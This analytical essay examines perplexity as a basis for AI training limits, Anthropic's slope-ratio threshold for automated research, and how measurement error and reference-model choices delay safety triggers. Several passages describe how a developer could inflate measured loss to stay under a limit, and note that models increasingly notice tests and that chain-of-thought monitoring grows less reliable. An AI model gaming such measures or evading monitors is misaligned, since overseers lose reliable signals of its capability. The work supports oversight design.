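On 22 November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published the company's loss figures in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), which proposes perplexity as a measure for comparing developers and informing shared safety standards. The figures cover 13 models trained since GPT-3.5 and were measured on a fixed set of text from OpenAI's own codebase that was kept out of training. The first two columns below come from overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). The last column is the geometric mean of the probabilities the model assigned to the correct tokens.

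| Model | Log-perplexity | Perplexity | Probability of the correct token |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 2.69 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 2.48 | 40% |
| First model with groundbreaking results in mathematics | 0.76 | 2.14 | 47% |
| Future models that Pachocki expects to bring further transformative abilities | 0.68–0.70 | 1.97–2.01 | 50–51% |

Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to the data. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. Going from a loss of 0.76 to 0.70 would take 2.7 years at the old rate and less than five months at the new one.

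*OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes most of Pachocki's argument for limits.

1. Most of a modern model's intelligence comes from pretraining, which in effect trains a compressor of text. Other methods mainly harness that intelligence.
2. Surprising new abilities therefore emerge mainly when compression improves.
3. Perplexity measures compression, and it does so whether people or AI systems did the research behind the model.
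4. If recent progress continues, models will reach a log-perplexity of about 0.68 to 0.70 and gain further transformative abilities. Nobody knows what these will be, and today's tests may not cover them.
5. Meanwhile, the main methods of checking whether a model is aligned will become less reliable, and models will become better at noticing that they are in a test.
6. Developers should therefore agree on common limits, "based on perplexity and other measurements", and not cross a limit until they have reached a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI.

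Compression and prediction are equivalent because a good predictor can store text in fewer bits by using short codes for tokens to which it gives high probability. The three tokens in the earlier example would take 3.3 bits in total, an average of 1.1 bits per token.

Pachocki's example of a milestone is a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring, the practice of having people or other models read the reasoning a model writes before it answers. In the September essay *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki (2026) reported that OpenAI could rely on this method less and less, partly because better pretraining makes models much smarter even when they write no reasoning. This is a good reason to tie limits to loss in particular, because a monitor has nothing to read when a model uses an ability that needs no written reasoning.

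The link between a given loss and a given danger is much weaker. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's remark that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss. A loss of 0.70 might signal that new abilities are coming, but a developer can't determine from it whether a model could help a novice make a pathogen. A framework could therefore use loss to decide when to test, but not to define a capability threshold.

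### Kaplan's reply

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, answered on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's own loss curve and called loss an excellent research tool, partly because it can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. But loss has three drawbacks as the basis for a limit.

First, loss does not reflect gains from RL. *Anthropic の研究* (oaoage, 2026), an AI-written summary on a Japanese site, lists models with similar losses but quite different scores on the AECI, Anthropic's internal capability index. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives the same AECI scores as that summary for GPT-4o and o3.

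| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

The loss barely changed between GPT-4o and o3, while the AECI rose by 22 points. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly the same loss but AECI scores of 130, 133 and 140. If developers had agreed never to go below a loss of 0.90, the limit would have ruled out GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, the more capable model.

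The figures also partly support Pachocki. Neither GPT-4o nor GPT-4.5 was a reasoning model, and the one with the lower loss scored 10 points higher. The most recent models follow the same pattern. 机器之心 describes an unreleased Anthropic model from November 2026 with a much lower loss than its predecessors and a much higher capability score than Claude Fable 5.2. Loss is therefore a fairly good guide to differences in ability between models with similar post-training, but a poor one when their post-training differs.

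Kaplan also says that developers can change the measured loss. According to oaoage, they could do this by changing how they put together the training or format the evaluation text. A developer trying to stay within a limit would want its loss to look high, and a high loss is easier to arrange than a low one. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov gives the extreme case of a model that never outputs the letter Z. Its perplexity is infinite because it gives some correct tokens a probability of zero, yet it could be as capable as any other model.

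A developer could evade a limit with a much subtler trick. Suppose a model with a loss of 0.76 usually gives a formatting mark a probability of 50 percent, and the mark makes up 1 percent of the tokens in the test text. If the developer trained the model to give the mark a probability of one in a million, the loss would rise by (13.82 − 0.69)/100, or 0.13, to 0.89. That is close to GPT-4's loss, but the model would be almost as useful as before. Davidmanheim thinks that loss is still harder to game than most measures, unless the developer sabotages it on purpose. A developer has a reason to sabotage it when a limit blocks a valuable product.

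The last drawback is that a limit on loss would push developers to get more of their gains from RL, which Kaplan thinks could be the more dangerous route. In a September essay that supports this worry, Pachocki warns that a model with mostly well-aligned thoughts can learn to bend them if developers train it hard enough on very difficult goals. But RL's biggest gains have come with written reasoning, which people can at least try to monitor, whereas better pretraining makes models more capable without written reasoning. Which route is more dangerous depends on how far people can trust what models write, and neither company has settled that question. According to oaoage, Kaplan describes the evidence in his post as preliminary and circumstantial.

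Lorica notes that developers could also use the waiting time to find better training methods. They could then make a sudden jump when the limit was lifted.

The two positions are closer than some headlines suggested. Pachocki proposed limits based on perplexity "and other measurements", and OpenAI itself pointed out that reasoning before an answer does not lower a model's perplexity. Kaplan wants to track general capability along with the ability to evade monitoring and how much AI is speeding up AI research. The main disagreement is over whether loss should be the central measure or one of several.

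### Why the companies' losses are not comparable

*Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) states that each company measures loss on its own data and in its own units. Some texts are easier to predict than others. For example, any model would have a lower loss on a codebase full of boilerplate than on one full of unusual algorithms.

The units differ because each company's models divide text into tokens differently. Anthropic's use many more tokens per word than OpenAI's, so each token is easier to predict and the loss per token is lower. Suppose two equally good models read the same 1,000 characters of code, and the negative logarithms add up to 200 for each.

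| | Tokens | Loss per token | Loss per character |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model with long tokens | 250 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| Model with short tokens | 320 | 0.625 | 0.20 |

A limit of 0.70 per token would allow the first model and forbid the second. Dividing by characters instead of tokens removes the difference. In reply to Davidmanheim's objection, OpenAI staff said that such an adjustment would not be hard.

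oaoage reports that the slopes of the two companies' curves can still be compared, but even slopes depend on the units. If both models in the example improved by 10 percent, their losses per token would fall by 0.08 and 0.0625. Dividing a company's recent slope by its earlier one cancels the units, so the statement that loss is falling seven times as fast as before is safer to compare than the rate itself.

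Similar problems may affect OpenAI's own series. Mowshowitz reports a concern that OpenAI did not correct for GPT-4o's new way of dividing text into tokens. If the new tokens were longer, the uncorrected figures would understate progress since GPT-4. OpenAI acknowledges that its held-out set is small. The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the curve is an artefact of measurement, which Mowshowitz doubts but does not rule out.

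### How much models improve at the same perplexity

Kaplan's pairs show that ability can rise while loss stays the same, but a few chosen pairs can't show how fast this usually happens. In a study published on 30 November 2026, Ivanov estimated the rate from 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026, with 8 billion to 1 trillion parameters. The sample included every such model with an ECI score and an available base model, except DeepSeek V4 Pro, which did not fit on the machine.

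Ivanov measured each base model's log-perplexity on web text, code and miscellaneous data, all written after the models' training data ended, and adjusted for differences in tokens. A regression then predicted a model's ECI from its log-perplexity and its release date:

ECI = *a* + *b* × log-perplexity + *c* × release date

The coefficient *c*, the yearly gain among models with the same perplexity, was 6.9 ECI points (95 percent interval: 4.8 to 9.0). The best open-weight models improved by 13.3 points a year over the same period, so the gain at fixed perplexity was 52 percent of theirs (interval: 35 to 75 percent).

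If the result also held for closed models, a cap on perplexity would slow progress by about half at most. In two years under a cap, models would still gain about 14 ECI points, more than two-thirds of the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. Ivanov does not consider this a decisive objection to a cap, since half the pace might be the right amount of slowing.

The regression explains 90 percent of the variation in ECI. The result hardly changes with the type of text, which weakens the objection that OpenAI's curve mainly reflects a growing share of code in the training data. But 19 models over 18 months are a small sample, and restricting it to a single developer changes the estimate more than changing the type of text does. The release date also captures everything besides perplexity that improved over time. If makers of open-weight models increasingly trained them to do well on benchmarks,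 as Epoch AI suspects some do, that would count as a gain at fixed perplexity.

The estimate is much less certain to hold under an actual cap on pretraining. None of the developers in the sample was under one, so they could choose how to divide their effort between pretraining and later training. Under a cap, they would presumably put more money and talent into RL and longer reasoning. Progress at fixed perplexity could then be faster than 6.9 points a year, or it could slow down if later training needs better base models to keep producing gains.

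### Which conditions of comparability loss meets

| Condition | Within one company | Between companies |
|---|---|---|
| Same ability | Yes for predicting text; no for overall capability if later training differs | The same, and the companies' texts may favour different skills |
| Same tasks | Yes, if the text stays fixed and out of training | No, each uses its own text |
| Same testing conditions | Yes, if the formatting and the amount of preceding text stay the same | Unknown |
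| Same scoring | Yes, if the company corrects for changes in tokens | No, the units differ |
| Room above and below both models | Yes, so far | Yes, so far |

Developers could fix most of the problems in the right-hand column by running their base models on the same new text and reporting loss per character. Ivanov did essentially the same for open-weight models. To do this for closed models, an outside tester would need access to the base models, which companies rarely release, and would have to rerun the old models whenever the text changed.

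Within one company, loss is most useful as an early trigger, judged against the company's previous models. A developer knows the loss before RL begins, so if it has fallen unusually far, the developer can start preparing for a full assessment months before there is a finished model to test. Developers should always test, even when loss has fallen only slightly, because under a rule based on loss alone, o3 would have counted as practically the same model as GPT-4o.

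## The rate of progress as a risk threshold

Some safety commitments depend on how fast models are improving rather than on how capable any one model is. Anthropic's policy treats a doubling of the pace of AI progress as a danger sign if automated research is a plausible cause. The worry is a feedback loop in which AI models help to build better models, which then help even more. A developer can't check for this by testing a single model. It has to place several model generations on one scale, calculate how fast they improved, and compare that pace with an earlier one. Any mistake in comparing generations therefore distorts the estimate used to decide whether the threshold has been crossed.

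### The wording of the threshold

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect on 8 July, and Anthropic still cited that version in its later report on Claude Mythos 5.1. A model can reach the threshold for automated AI research and development (R&D) in two ways. One is that Anthropic's models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. The other is "dramatic acceleration", which has two conditions:

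1. Anthropic observes or expects AI capabilities overall to improve at double the baseline rate. The baseline is the rate it would expect without significant AI contributions to research, or the fastest rate it has seen without them over at least three model generations, whichever is higher.
2. Automation is plausibly a large part of the cause, as opposed to more staff, more computing power or general productivity, so that the trend seems likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

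The wording of Anthropic's threshold has changed several times. In March 2025 the policy referred to a dramatic acceleration in "the rate of effective scaling". In version 3.0, from February 2026, the test was whether AI could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". Readers could take this to mean doubling researchers' productivity, so Anthropic (2026) explained in version 3.1 that it meant doubling the rate of progress in aggregate capabilities. That is much harder, because research also depends on computing power, which does not double when researchers work twice as fast.

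In version 3.4, Anthropic also decided that steady or slowing progress would not cross the threshold, even if progress would be far slower without AI tools, because the trend might continue. It added that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

In Anthropic's example, compute and algorithmic efficiency each grow threefold in a baseline year, which multiplies effective compute by 9. At twice that pace, two baseline years of progress happen in one, which multiplies it by 81. The rows below the first are hypothetical.

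| Year | Growth in compute | Growth in efficiency | Total | Pace | Threshold crossed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 3× | 3× | 9× | 1 | No |
| Far more chips | 27× | 3× | 81× | 2 | No |
| Automated research | 3× | 27× | 81× | 2 | Yes |
| Automated research, no new chips | 1× | 9× | 9× | 1 | No |

The second and third years would look identical on a chart of capabilities, so a developer could not use test scores to tell them apart. In the final year, AI has doubled the pace of algorithmic progress, yet the chart shows nothing unusual. Anthropic's reason for excluding this case is fair but incomplete, because if the company then resumed buying chips at the old rate, the overall pace of progress would jump to 1.5 times the baseline without any further advance in automation.

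The baseline has also changed. Epoch AI found that the best ECI score rose almost twice as fast after April 2024 as in the two years before. If that faster period is used as the baseline because AI didn't contribute significantly to it, progress now has to reach nearly four times the 2022 to 2024 rate to count as a doubling. A baseline of 2018 to 2024 would have set a lower threshold.

### How Anthropic calculates the slope ratio

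Anthropic introduced its measure of the pace in April 2026, in the report on Claude Mythos Preview. The calculation has five steps.

1. Anthropic combines its own test results with public ones. The data cover about 300 models, mostly from Epoch AI's public set, and hundreds of benchmarks, mostly internal. A model tested with and without written reasoning counts as two models.
2. It applies the ECI's linking formula to these results, which gives each model a value on the company's own index, the AECI.
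3. It keeps only those of its own models that set a new record, each at its best settings. There were eight up to Claude Opus 4.6.
4. It picks one of these models as a breakpoint and fits one straight line to the values before it and another to the values after it.
5. It divides the later slope by the earlier one. A slope ratio of 2 means that the pace has doubled.

Anthropic repeats the last two steps with each of the three models before the newest one as the breakpoint.

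Unlike a percentage gain, the ratio does not depend on the scale's arbitrary zero, but it is accurate only if steps of equal size represent equal gains in capability across the scale. If the upper part of the scale is stretched by 10% relative to the lower part, the ratio will be 10% too high.

Outsiders cannot repeat the calculation exactly, because most of the benchmarks are internal and only a few models and tests link them to public scores. Anthropic first published the AECI as a chart without a table of values, so abstatisticalconsulting had to extract the numbers from the image for *Predicting Time Horizon from Anthropic's Internal ECI*.

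### The result for Mythos Preview

The slope ratio for Mythos Preview was between 1.86 and 4.3, depending on the breakpoint. The pace rose from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year with the break at Opus 4.5, and from 15.7 to 67.4 with the break at Opus 4.6. The lower ratio is just under the 2 that a doubling requires, and the higher one is more than twice that.

A simplified version shows why the breakpoint matters so much. In its report on Claude Opus 4.7, Anthropic put the earlier slope at 13.6 points a year and Mythos Preview 5.8 points above that line. Suppose that the model at the breakpoint was exactly on the line and that Mythos Preview came out *t* years later. Then

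slope ratio = (13.6*t* + 5.8)/(13.6*t*)

| Time since the breakpoint | Gain expected from the trend | Actual gain | Slope ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 2.3 | 8.1 | 3.6 |
| 3 months | 3.4 | 9.2 | 2.7 |
| 5 months | 5.7 | 11.5 | 2.0 |
| 12 months | 13.6 | 19.4 | 1.4 |

The excess is 5.8 points in every row, but it looks like a much larger acceleration over a short window than over a year. Anthropic's two ratios follow this pattern, since Opus 4.6 came out two months before Mythos Preview and Opus 4.5 about four and a half months before it, though Anthropic's fitted lines differ somewhat from the simple version.

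The ratio also depends on release dates. If Anthropic had announced the same model a month later, the gain since Opus 4.6 would have been spread over three months and the ratio would have been 2.4 instead of 3.6. A rule based on this ratio should therefore fix the window in advance and probably date models by when they finished training.

Mythos Preview's score is also uncertain because most of the benchmarks are too easy for the model. If its true score were 2 points lower, the five-month ratio would be 1.7.

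Anthropic's error bars for it are "quite large", and they probably should be larger. Anthropic refitted the scale 100 times, each time with a random 80 percent of the benchmarks, and reported the range that contained 95 percent of the results. Because any two of these selections share most of their benchmarks, the refits understate the uncertainty. For a simple average, they would vary only half as much as estimates from fresh sets of benchmarks, each as large as the full set. Anthropic names the choice of benchmarks as its greatest uncertainty, since a different reasonable selection could bring out or hide the model's strengths.

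Anthropic also checked the result by removing families of benchmarks and groups of models. In addition, it refitted the scale at each past release date with only the data available then, to see whether every new model looks like a break in the trend when it first appears. It concluded that the trajectory had bent upward by an amount that varied significantly with the data and method. The upward bend is fairly secure, since even the lowest ratio is well above 1, but the threshold depends on the size of the bend, which is uncertain.

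### Whether automation caused the bend

Anthropic decided that Mythos Preview did not cross the threshold, though with less confidence than for any earlier model. It gave four reasons for thinking AI had not doubled the pace of progress.

Anthropic's most direct evidence is that it interviewed the people behind the gains it could identify, who said that they had made the advances without significant help from the AI models of the time. If they are right, that mostly settles whether AI caused the gains. But the details are confidential, and Anthropic describes this as the evidence it is "least able to substantiate publicly", although external reviewers saw more. Interviews about particular advances could also miss many small contributions from AI, such as faster coding and quicker experiments. Outside observers pointed to model size as another explanation that does not involve automation.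 Mythos Preview costs about five times as much as its predecessor, which suggests that it is much larger, and a jump in size is hard to repeat every few months.

Anthropic also argued that the slope measures past progress, while the threshold concerns future progress. By this argument, any acceleration that led to Mythos Preview would have come from earlier, weaker models, so the slope reveals little about what Mythos Preview itself can do for research. *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, from the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, objects that this reasoning is backward, because if weaker models had produced a large acceleration, a stronger one should produce more. The objection is correct. Version 3.4 also counts acceleration that Anthropic expects, so evidence that earlier models had sped up research would make it harder to defend a finding that Mythos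 Preview does not meet the threshold.

Technical staff estimated that Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive as they would be with no AI. Anthropic argued that research also needs computing power to test ideas at scale, and estimated that overall progress had sped up by less than a factor of two. It estimated that doubling the rate of progress would take roughly ten times the uplift it saw, or about a 40-fold increase in productivity.

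Redwood Research reached a very different figure with a simple model. If all staff worked *X* times as fast with the same computing power for experiments, then

pace of AI progress = ⅔ × *X*^0.55 + ⅓

The exponent reflects how much research depends on labour rather than experiments. The final third of progress comes from larger training runs, which faster staff do not affect. With *X* at 4, progress would be about 1.75 times as fast. The result depends heavily on the exponent, and Redwood Research also considers values of 0.3 and 0.7 somewhat plausible.

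| Exponent | Pace if staff work 4 times as fast | Speed-up of staff needed to double the pace |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.3 | 21-fold |
| 0.55 | 1.8 | 5.3-fold |
| 0.7 | 2.1 | 3.7-fold |

In this model, a 40-fold requirement implies an exponent of about 0.25, which is below the whole range. Diminishing returns, which Anthropic counts and Redwood Research leaves out, may explain part of the gap. Even so, a fourfold speed-up of everything staff do would put the company close to the threshold and possibly past it.

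Redwood Research doubts that the speed-up was anywhere near that large. Its own rough guess was 1.55-fold, which would make progress only about 1.2 times as fast. The survey may have measured how much longer people would need to do their current tasks without AI. Someone who would need four times as long is not necessarily four times as useful to the company with AI, because some of those tasks are worth doing only with AI.

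Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a March 2026 poll of 130 research employees, whose median answer was about four times as much output on certain kinds of project. The poll was informal and opt-in, with fixed answer options, so the figure is weak evidence in either direction.

Records of actual work are not much easier to interpret. Anthropic's engineers produced eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as before, but the company thinks this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. METR (2026) showed that an eightfold rise is consistent with two quite different situations. In one, coding has become at least 23 times as fast but other work holds researchers back, which in METR's calculation leaves an overall uplift of 2.75. In the other, coding has sped up much less, but it substitutes so well for other work that researchers spend almost all their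 time on it.

Anthropic's remaining reason was that when it checked early claims of major research contributions by Mythos Preview, the contributions turned out to be smaller than claimed. In some cases, the model had reliably carried out a person's plan rather than made a discovery. Anthropic acknowledges a selection effect, because it followed up only on positive claims. Those checks could identify contributions that people had overrated, but not ones that nobody had noticed.

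Anthropic relied most on its judgement that the model was not close to replacing its researchers, which is the other route to the threshold. In a survey of 18 staff, one thought that Mythos Preview could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer, and four gave it a 50 percent chance of doing so after three months of work on the software around it. Anthropic considered it unlikely that a model could dramatically speed up research without being able to replace many senior staff. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) had criticised the company's February risk report, which covered only Opus 4.6 and weaker models, for missing the possibility of substantial acceleration before full automation. The criticism applies here too, because a threshold for acceleration is useful mainly if it can take effect before full replacement.

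Anthropic's conclusion about Mythos Preview was probably right. The main evidence for it is the interviews and the low estimates of real uplift. However, the threshold in Anthropic's policy requires only that automation be a plausible cause of the doubling, and confidential interviews are weak evidence for ruling that out.

### Later models

In spring 2026, Benjamin Todd wrote in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that Anthropic might be driving the start of an acceleration, but that it was too early to tell. The next models did not show an acceleration. Claude Opus 4.7, released nine days after the announcement of Mythos Preview, was 1.0 point above the old trend line, well within the usual scatter. In late May, Anthropic reported an AECI of 155.5 for Claude Opus 4.8.

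That figure came from 11 evaluations, whereas earlier ones had used 25, so Anthropic rightly recalculated the older models' scores on the same 11. This gave 154.1 for Opus 4.7 and 158.3 for Mythos Preview. The 4.2-point gap is close to the gap of about 4.5 points that the trend figures imply. Opus 4.8 gained 1.4 points on Opus 4.7 in six weeks, a rate of about 12 points a year, so the Opus models were still improving at the old pace.

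This is only weak evidence against an acceleration. Anthropic's staff had used Mythos Preview for just seven weeks when Opus 4.7 came out. The slope ratio also stayed at 1.86 to 4.3 because neither Opus model set a record. A ratio based on records doesn't change until the company discloses a stronger model, even if its research has sped up in the meantime.

In June, Anthropic described Claude Fable 5 as being on the expected trendline, and METR's test results were consistent with this. Whether this is reassuring depends on whether the trendline includes Mythos Preview. If it does, the faster pace had continued, and if it doesn't, the spring jump was temporary.

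Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports that by August Anthropic acknowledged that AI was significantly speeding up its research, but did not yet believe the work was going twice as fast as it would without AI. The August risk report also covered an unreleased model, Model 2, which Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* was only 1.5 AECI points ahead, or about a month of progress. However, it scored 62.8 percent on a test of how well models can substitute for Anthropic's researchers, compared with 54.8 for Mythos Preview and 50.3 for Mythos 5. Mowshowitz suspects that Anthropic built it for internal research and left out many general skills. If so, an index of general ability is a poor way to detect the first signs of automated research, because the model that speeds up research most may score barely higher on the index.

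In its review of that report, METR found it plausible that the July models had already crossed the threshold. Anthropic still rated the risk as low for Mythos 5.1, which it placed well below its human researchers and engineers. By the release of Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 in early November, the company thought it might be about to meet the threshold. Seven months earlier, it had found that Mythos Preview was below the threshold.

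### How soon a doubling would show

Ho and colleagues found that their linking method could detect a rapid acceleration built into simulated data. Real data are harder to work with because each company releases only a few record-setting models a year.

A rough calculation shows how long it might take to detect a faster pace. Suppose the pace doubles from 13.6 to 27.2 points a year and individual models scatter around the trend with a standard deviation of 2 points. A model released two months later would be 2.3 points above the old trend line, which could easily be chance. After about four months the excess would be 4.5 points, more than two standard deviations, and a developer would have good reason to suspect a change.

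At that stage, nobody could tell a faster pace from a single jump. After a jump, later models would stay the same distance above the old trend line, but at double the pace they would rise another 1.1 points above it each month. The difference between two models' scores has a standard deviation of about 2.8 points, so telling the two explanations apart would take another five months. By then nine months would have passed, and if the pace had doubled, they would have brought as much progress as eighteen months at the old pace.

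The pace of progress on the public ECI also depends on the window chosen. Scores rose by 20 points between Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024 and GPT-5 in August 2025, or about 18 points a year. They rose another 24 points, to 174, by Fable 5.2 in November 2026, or about 19 points a year, so the pace hardly changed on this comparison. But Fable 5.1, which scored 166, must have come out after 24 July, when Anthropic still named Fable 5 as its most capable generally available model. The last 8 points therefore took at most three and a half months, which is a pace of at least 27 points a year, or at least 1.5 times the 2024–25 pace. Epoch AI has also published a score of 164 for Fable 5.1, which would make the ratio at least 1.9.

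A developer can reduce the delay by also tracking pretraining loss, which does not depend on the supply of hard benchmarks. The sevenfold change of pace in OpenAI's loss curve is too large to be scatter, but its cause can't be identified from the curve alone, because bigger training runs and better methods both lower loss.

Even a clear doubling in the rate of progress can have nothing to do with automation. The faster progress that Epoch AI found after April 2024 roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models, which were trained in a new way. Test scores alone can't show what caused an acceleration. A developer also needs records of how much computing power went into each model and into experiments, how many people worked on the model, and how long comparable projects take with and without AI. Controlled trials in which some teams give up their AI tools would be the most convincing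 evidence. These trials are expensive and become more so as the tools improve, so it makes sense to run them before progress accelerates.

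## How measurement choices decide when commitments take effect

Anthropic's threshold for the pace of progress requires data on several model generations. Most other relative triggers compare only two models, a new one and an earlier one whose risks the developer has already examined. Their wording usually doesn't specify how large the difference must be, and sometimes doesn't specify which earlier model to use.

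### The triggers now in force

Under the current version (3.4) of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company publishes a risk report every three to six months. Between reports, it must publish an off-cycle analysis if it releases a model that is "significantly more capable" than every model whose risks it has already analysed publicly. The policy sets no numerical threshold for "significantly". For a model used only inside the company, the test is whether its risks from misalignment or automated research significantly exceed those of the models already analysed. Anthropic then has 30 days to publish, but the 30 days start when it determines that the model meets this description, so a slow determination postpones the deadline.

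The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers any new or updated deployment with a "plausible chance" of reaching a capability threshold that existing safeguards don't address. OpenAI runs automated tests on every frontier model it plans to release, however small the gain over the last one. Comparisons with earlier models matter mainly for other systems. The framework covers an agent used only inside the company if the agent is a "substantial increase in the capability frontier", and a minor update if capability rises unexpectedly and significantly. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of company leaders, decides unclear cases. OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it would revise the framework, but still applied this version to its Astra model in September.

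OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a rule that also uses a named reference model. The company requires automated monitoring whenever "models of Sol capability or higher", meaning GPT-5.6 Sol, use tools during RL training or evaluation. A model gains ability during training, so OpenAI has to decide at what point in a run the new model has caught up with Sol.

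In Europe, a comparison between models can release a developer from a duty. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* explains how the company meets California's law and the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. Every six months, OpenAI decides whether to update its report on its most capable models. It considers an update unnecessary in three cases: the model's capabilities have not materially changed, OpenAI plans to release a more capable model within a month, or the model counts as "similarly safe or safer" under the Code. The last case requires a reference model whose risks the developer has already found acceptable.

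Google DeepMind instead compares each model with a fixed score, called an alert threshold. Gemini 3 Pro has already exceeded the threshold for hacking. This method needs no earlier model as a baseline, but once a model exceeds the score, the alert is no longer informative, because every later model that is at least as strong will exceed it too. Google then has to set a harder threshold or examine each new model fully.

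### The trigger that Anthropic replaced

Anthropic used to define its relative trigger in numbers. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), staff compared a new model with the last one that had undergone a comprehensive assessment. The new model was "notably more capable", and needed an assessment of its own, if either of two conditions held:

1. Its results on automated tests in risky domains had improved by as much as a fourfold increase in effective compute would predict.
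2. Six months' worth of fine-tuning and other elicitation improvements had accumulated.

If neither condition was met, the policy required no further testing. The executive responsible for the policy could still order an assessment, but had no express power to waive one. This was a sensible safeguard because the executive's discretion could only make the rule stricter.

The second condition covered gains from training after pretraining, which the first missed because Anthropic defined effective compute by the performance of pretrained models. The company counted months because it had no metric for those gains. In October 2024 it doubled the period from three months to six because frequent testing left teams less time for thorough tests and better methods.

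A calendar-based rule becomes weaker as progress speeds up. The public ECI rose about 18 points a year in 2024–25, or about 9 points in six months. At the latest pace of at least 27 points a year, the six-month gain would be at least 13.5 points. Anthropic's current risk reports may also be up to six months apart, so the off-cycle rule has to cover developments between reports.

In February 2026, version 3.0 of the policy dropped the fourfold trigger and introduced the risk reports. Anthropic presented this complete rewrite as the result of more than two years' experience with the policy's benefits and shortcomings.

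### How error delays a trigger

Suppose a rule requires a full assessment when a new model gains 5 points on an index, and each model's score has an independent standard error of 2 points. The standard error of the gain is

√(2² + 2²) ≈ 2.83

If the true gain is exactly 5 points, the measured gain will fall below 5 half the time, and the developer will miss it. The developer would miss even a true gain of 7 points about a quarter of the time.

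To catch 95 percent of true 5-point gains, the developer has to act on a much smaller measured gain:

5 − 1.645 × 2.83 ≈ 0.35

At that level, a new model that is no better than the old one would trigger an assessment 45 percent of the time. More precise measurement makes these false alarms much less common.

| Measurement | Standard error of the gain | Measured gain that catches 95% of true 5-point gains | False alarms when the true gain is zero |
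|---|---|---|---|
| Independent errors of 2 points | 2.83 | 0.35 | 45% |
| The same, but errors have a correlation of 0.6 because both models took the same tasks | 1.79 | 2.1 | 12.5% |
| Independent errors of 1 point | 1.41 | 2.7 | 3% |

A developer with noisy tests therefore has to choose between missing many real advances and assessing almost every new model. Assessing almost every model is usually better, since a needless assessment takes some staff time, while a missed assessment can leave a dangerous model without safeguards. OpenAI avoids the choice, at least for the automated tests, by testing every frontier model before release.

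The same arithmetic applies to a "similarly safe" exemption. The developer should have to show that a gain of 5 points over the reference model is unlikely. With independent errors of 2 points, this requires a measured gain below 0.35 points at 95 percent confidence, the same figure as before. It is not enough that the new model's score is not significantly higher than the reference model's. A conventional significance test requires a difference of about 5.5 points, so a model that is truly 5 points stronger would pass as similar 58 percent of the time.

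### How small steps add up

Risk creep affects rules set in points as well as those set in percentages. If a rule applies only when a release scores at least 5 points above the previous one, five successive releases that each gain 4 points will never trigger it, even though the total gain is 20 points.

| Release | Points above the starting model | Gain over the previous release | Gain over the last fully assessed model |
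|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 2 | 8 | 4 | 8: assessment |
| 3 | 12 | 4 | 4 |
| 4 | 16 | 4 | 8: assessment |
| 5 | 20 | 4 | 4 |

The table assumes perfect measurement. With the errors from the previous example, a 4-point step would appear to exceed 5 points about 36 percent of the time, so a rule that compares consecutive models would trigger some assessments by chance. Comparing each model with the last assessed one reduces the role of chance, because the true gain grows while the error stays the same. At a true gain of 8 points, the rule would trigger an assessment 86 percent of the time. However, an error in the baseline affects every later comparison. If the assessed model's score was 3 points too high, every gain over it will look 3 points too small until somebody retests that model.

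Anthropic's old trigger compared a new model with the last comprehensively assessed one. The current trigger is more exposed to creep. In April 2026, the system card for Claude Mythos Preview described a comparison with the models in the last risk report. Anthropic revised the off-cycle rule in May and now compares a new model with every model whose risks it has analysed publicly, including those analysed only in a system card. Because each new model comes with a system card, each release can become part of the baseline for the next. The regular risk reports limit the creep because they must cover every publicly deployed model, but they may come six months apart.

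Some thresholds avoid creep by fixing the baseline at a past date, so it does not rise with each release. OpenAI measures a model's help to a novice in biology against the tools available in 2021, and its effect on AI research against researchers' productivity in 2024. These baselines become harder to measure over time. Few researchers still work as they did in 2024, so OpenAI increasingly has to estimate what they could have done without today's models.

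### The choice of reference model: Claude Opus 4.8

In late May 2026, Anthropic held that Claude Opus 4.8 did not advance the frontier beyond Mythos Preview, whose AECI was 2.8 points higher. Under the current wording, this finding means no off-cycle analysis is due, because a model can't be significantly more capable than all its predecessors if it is weaker than one of them.

Measurement error is unlikely to have changed the answer. If each score had an independent standard error of 2 points, there would be about a 16 percent chance that Opus 4.8 was actually the stronger model, but less than a 1 percent chance that it was 5 points stronger. The choice of reference model matters more. The gain was 1.4 points over Opus 4.7, but it would have been larger over Opus 4.6, the strongest model in the February risk report, strengthening the case for a separate analysis.

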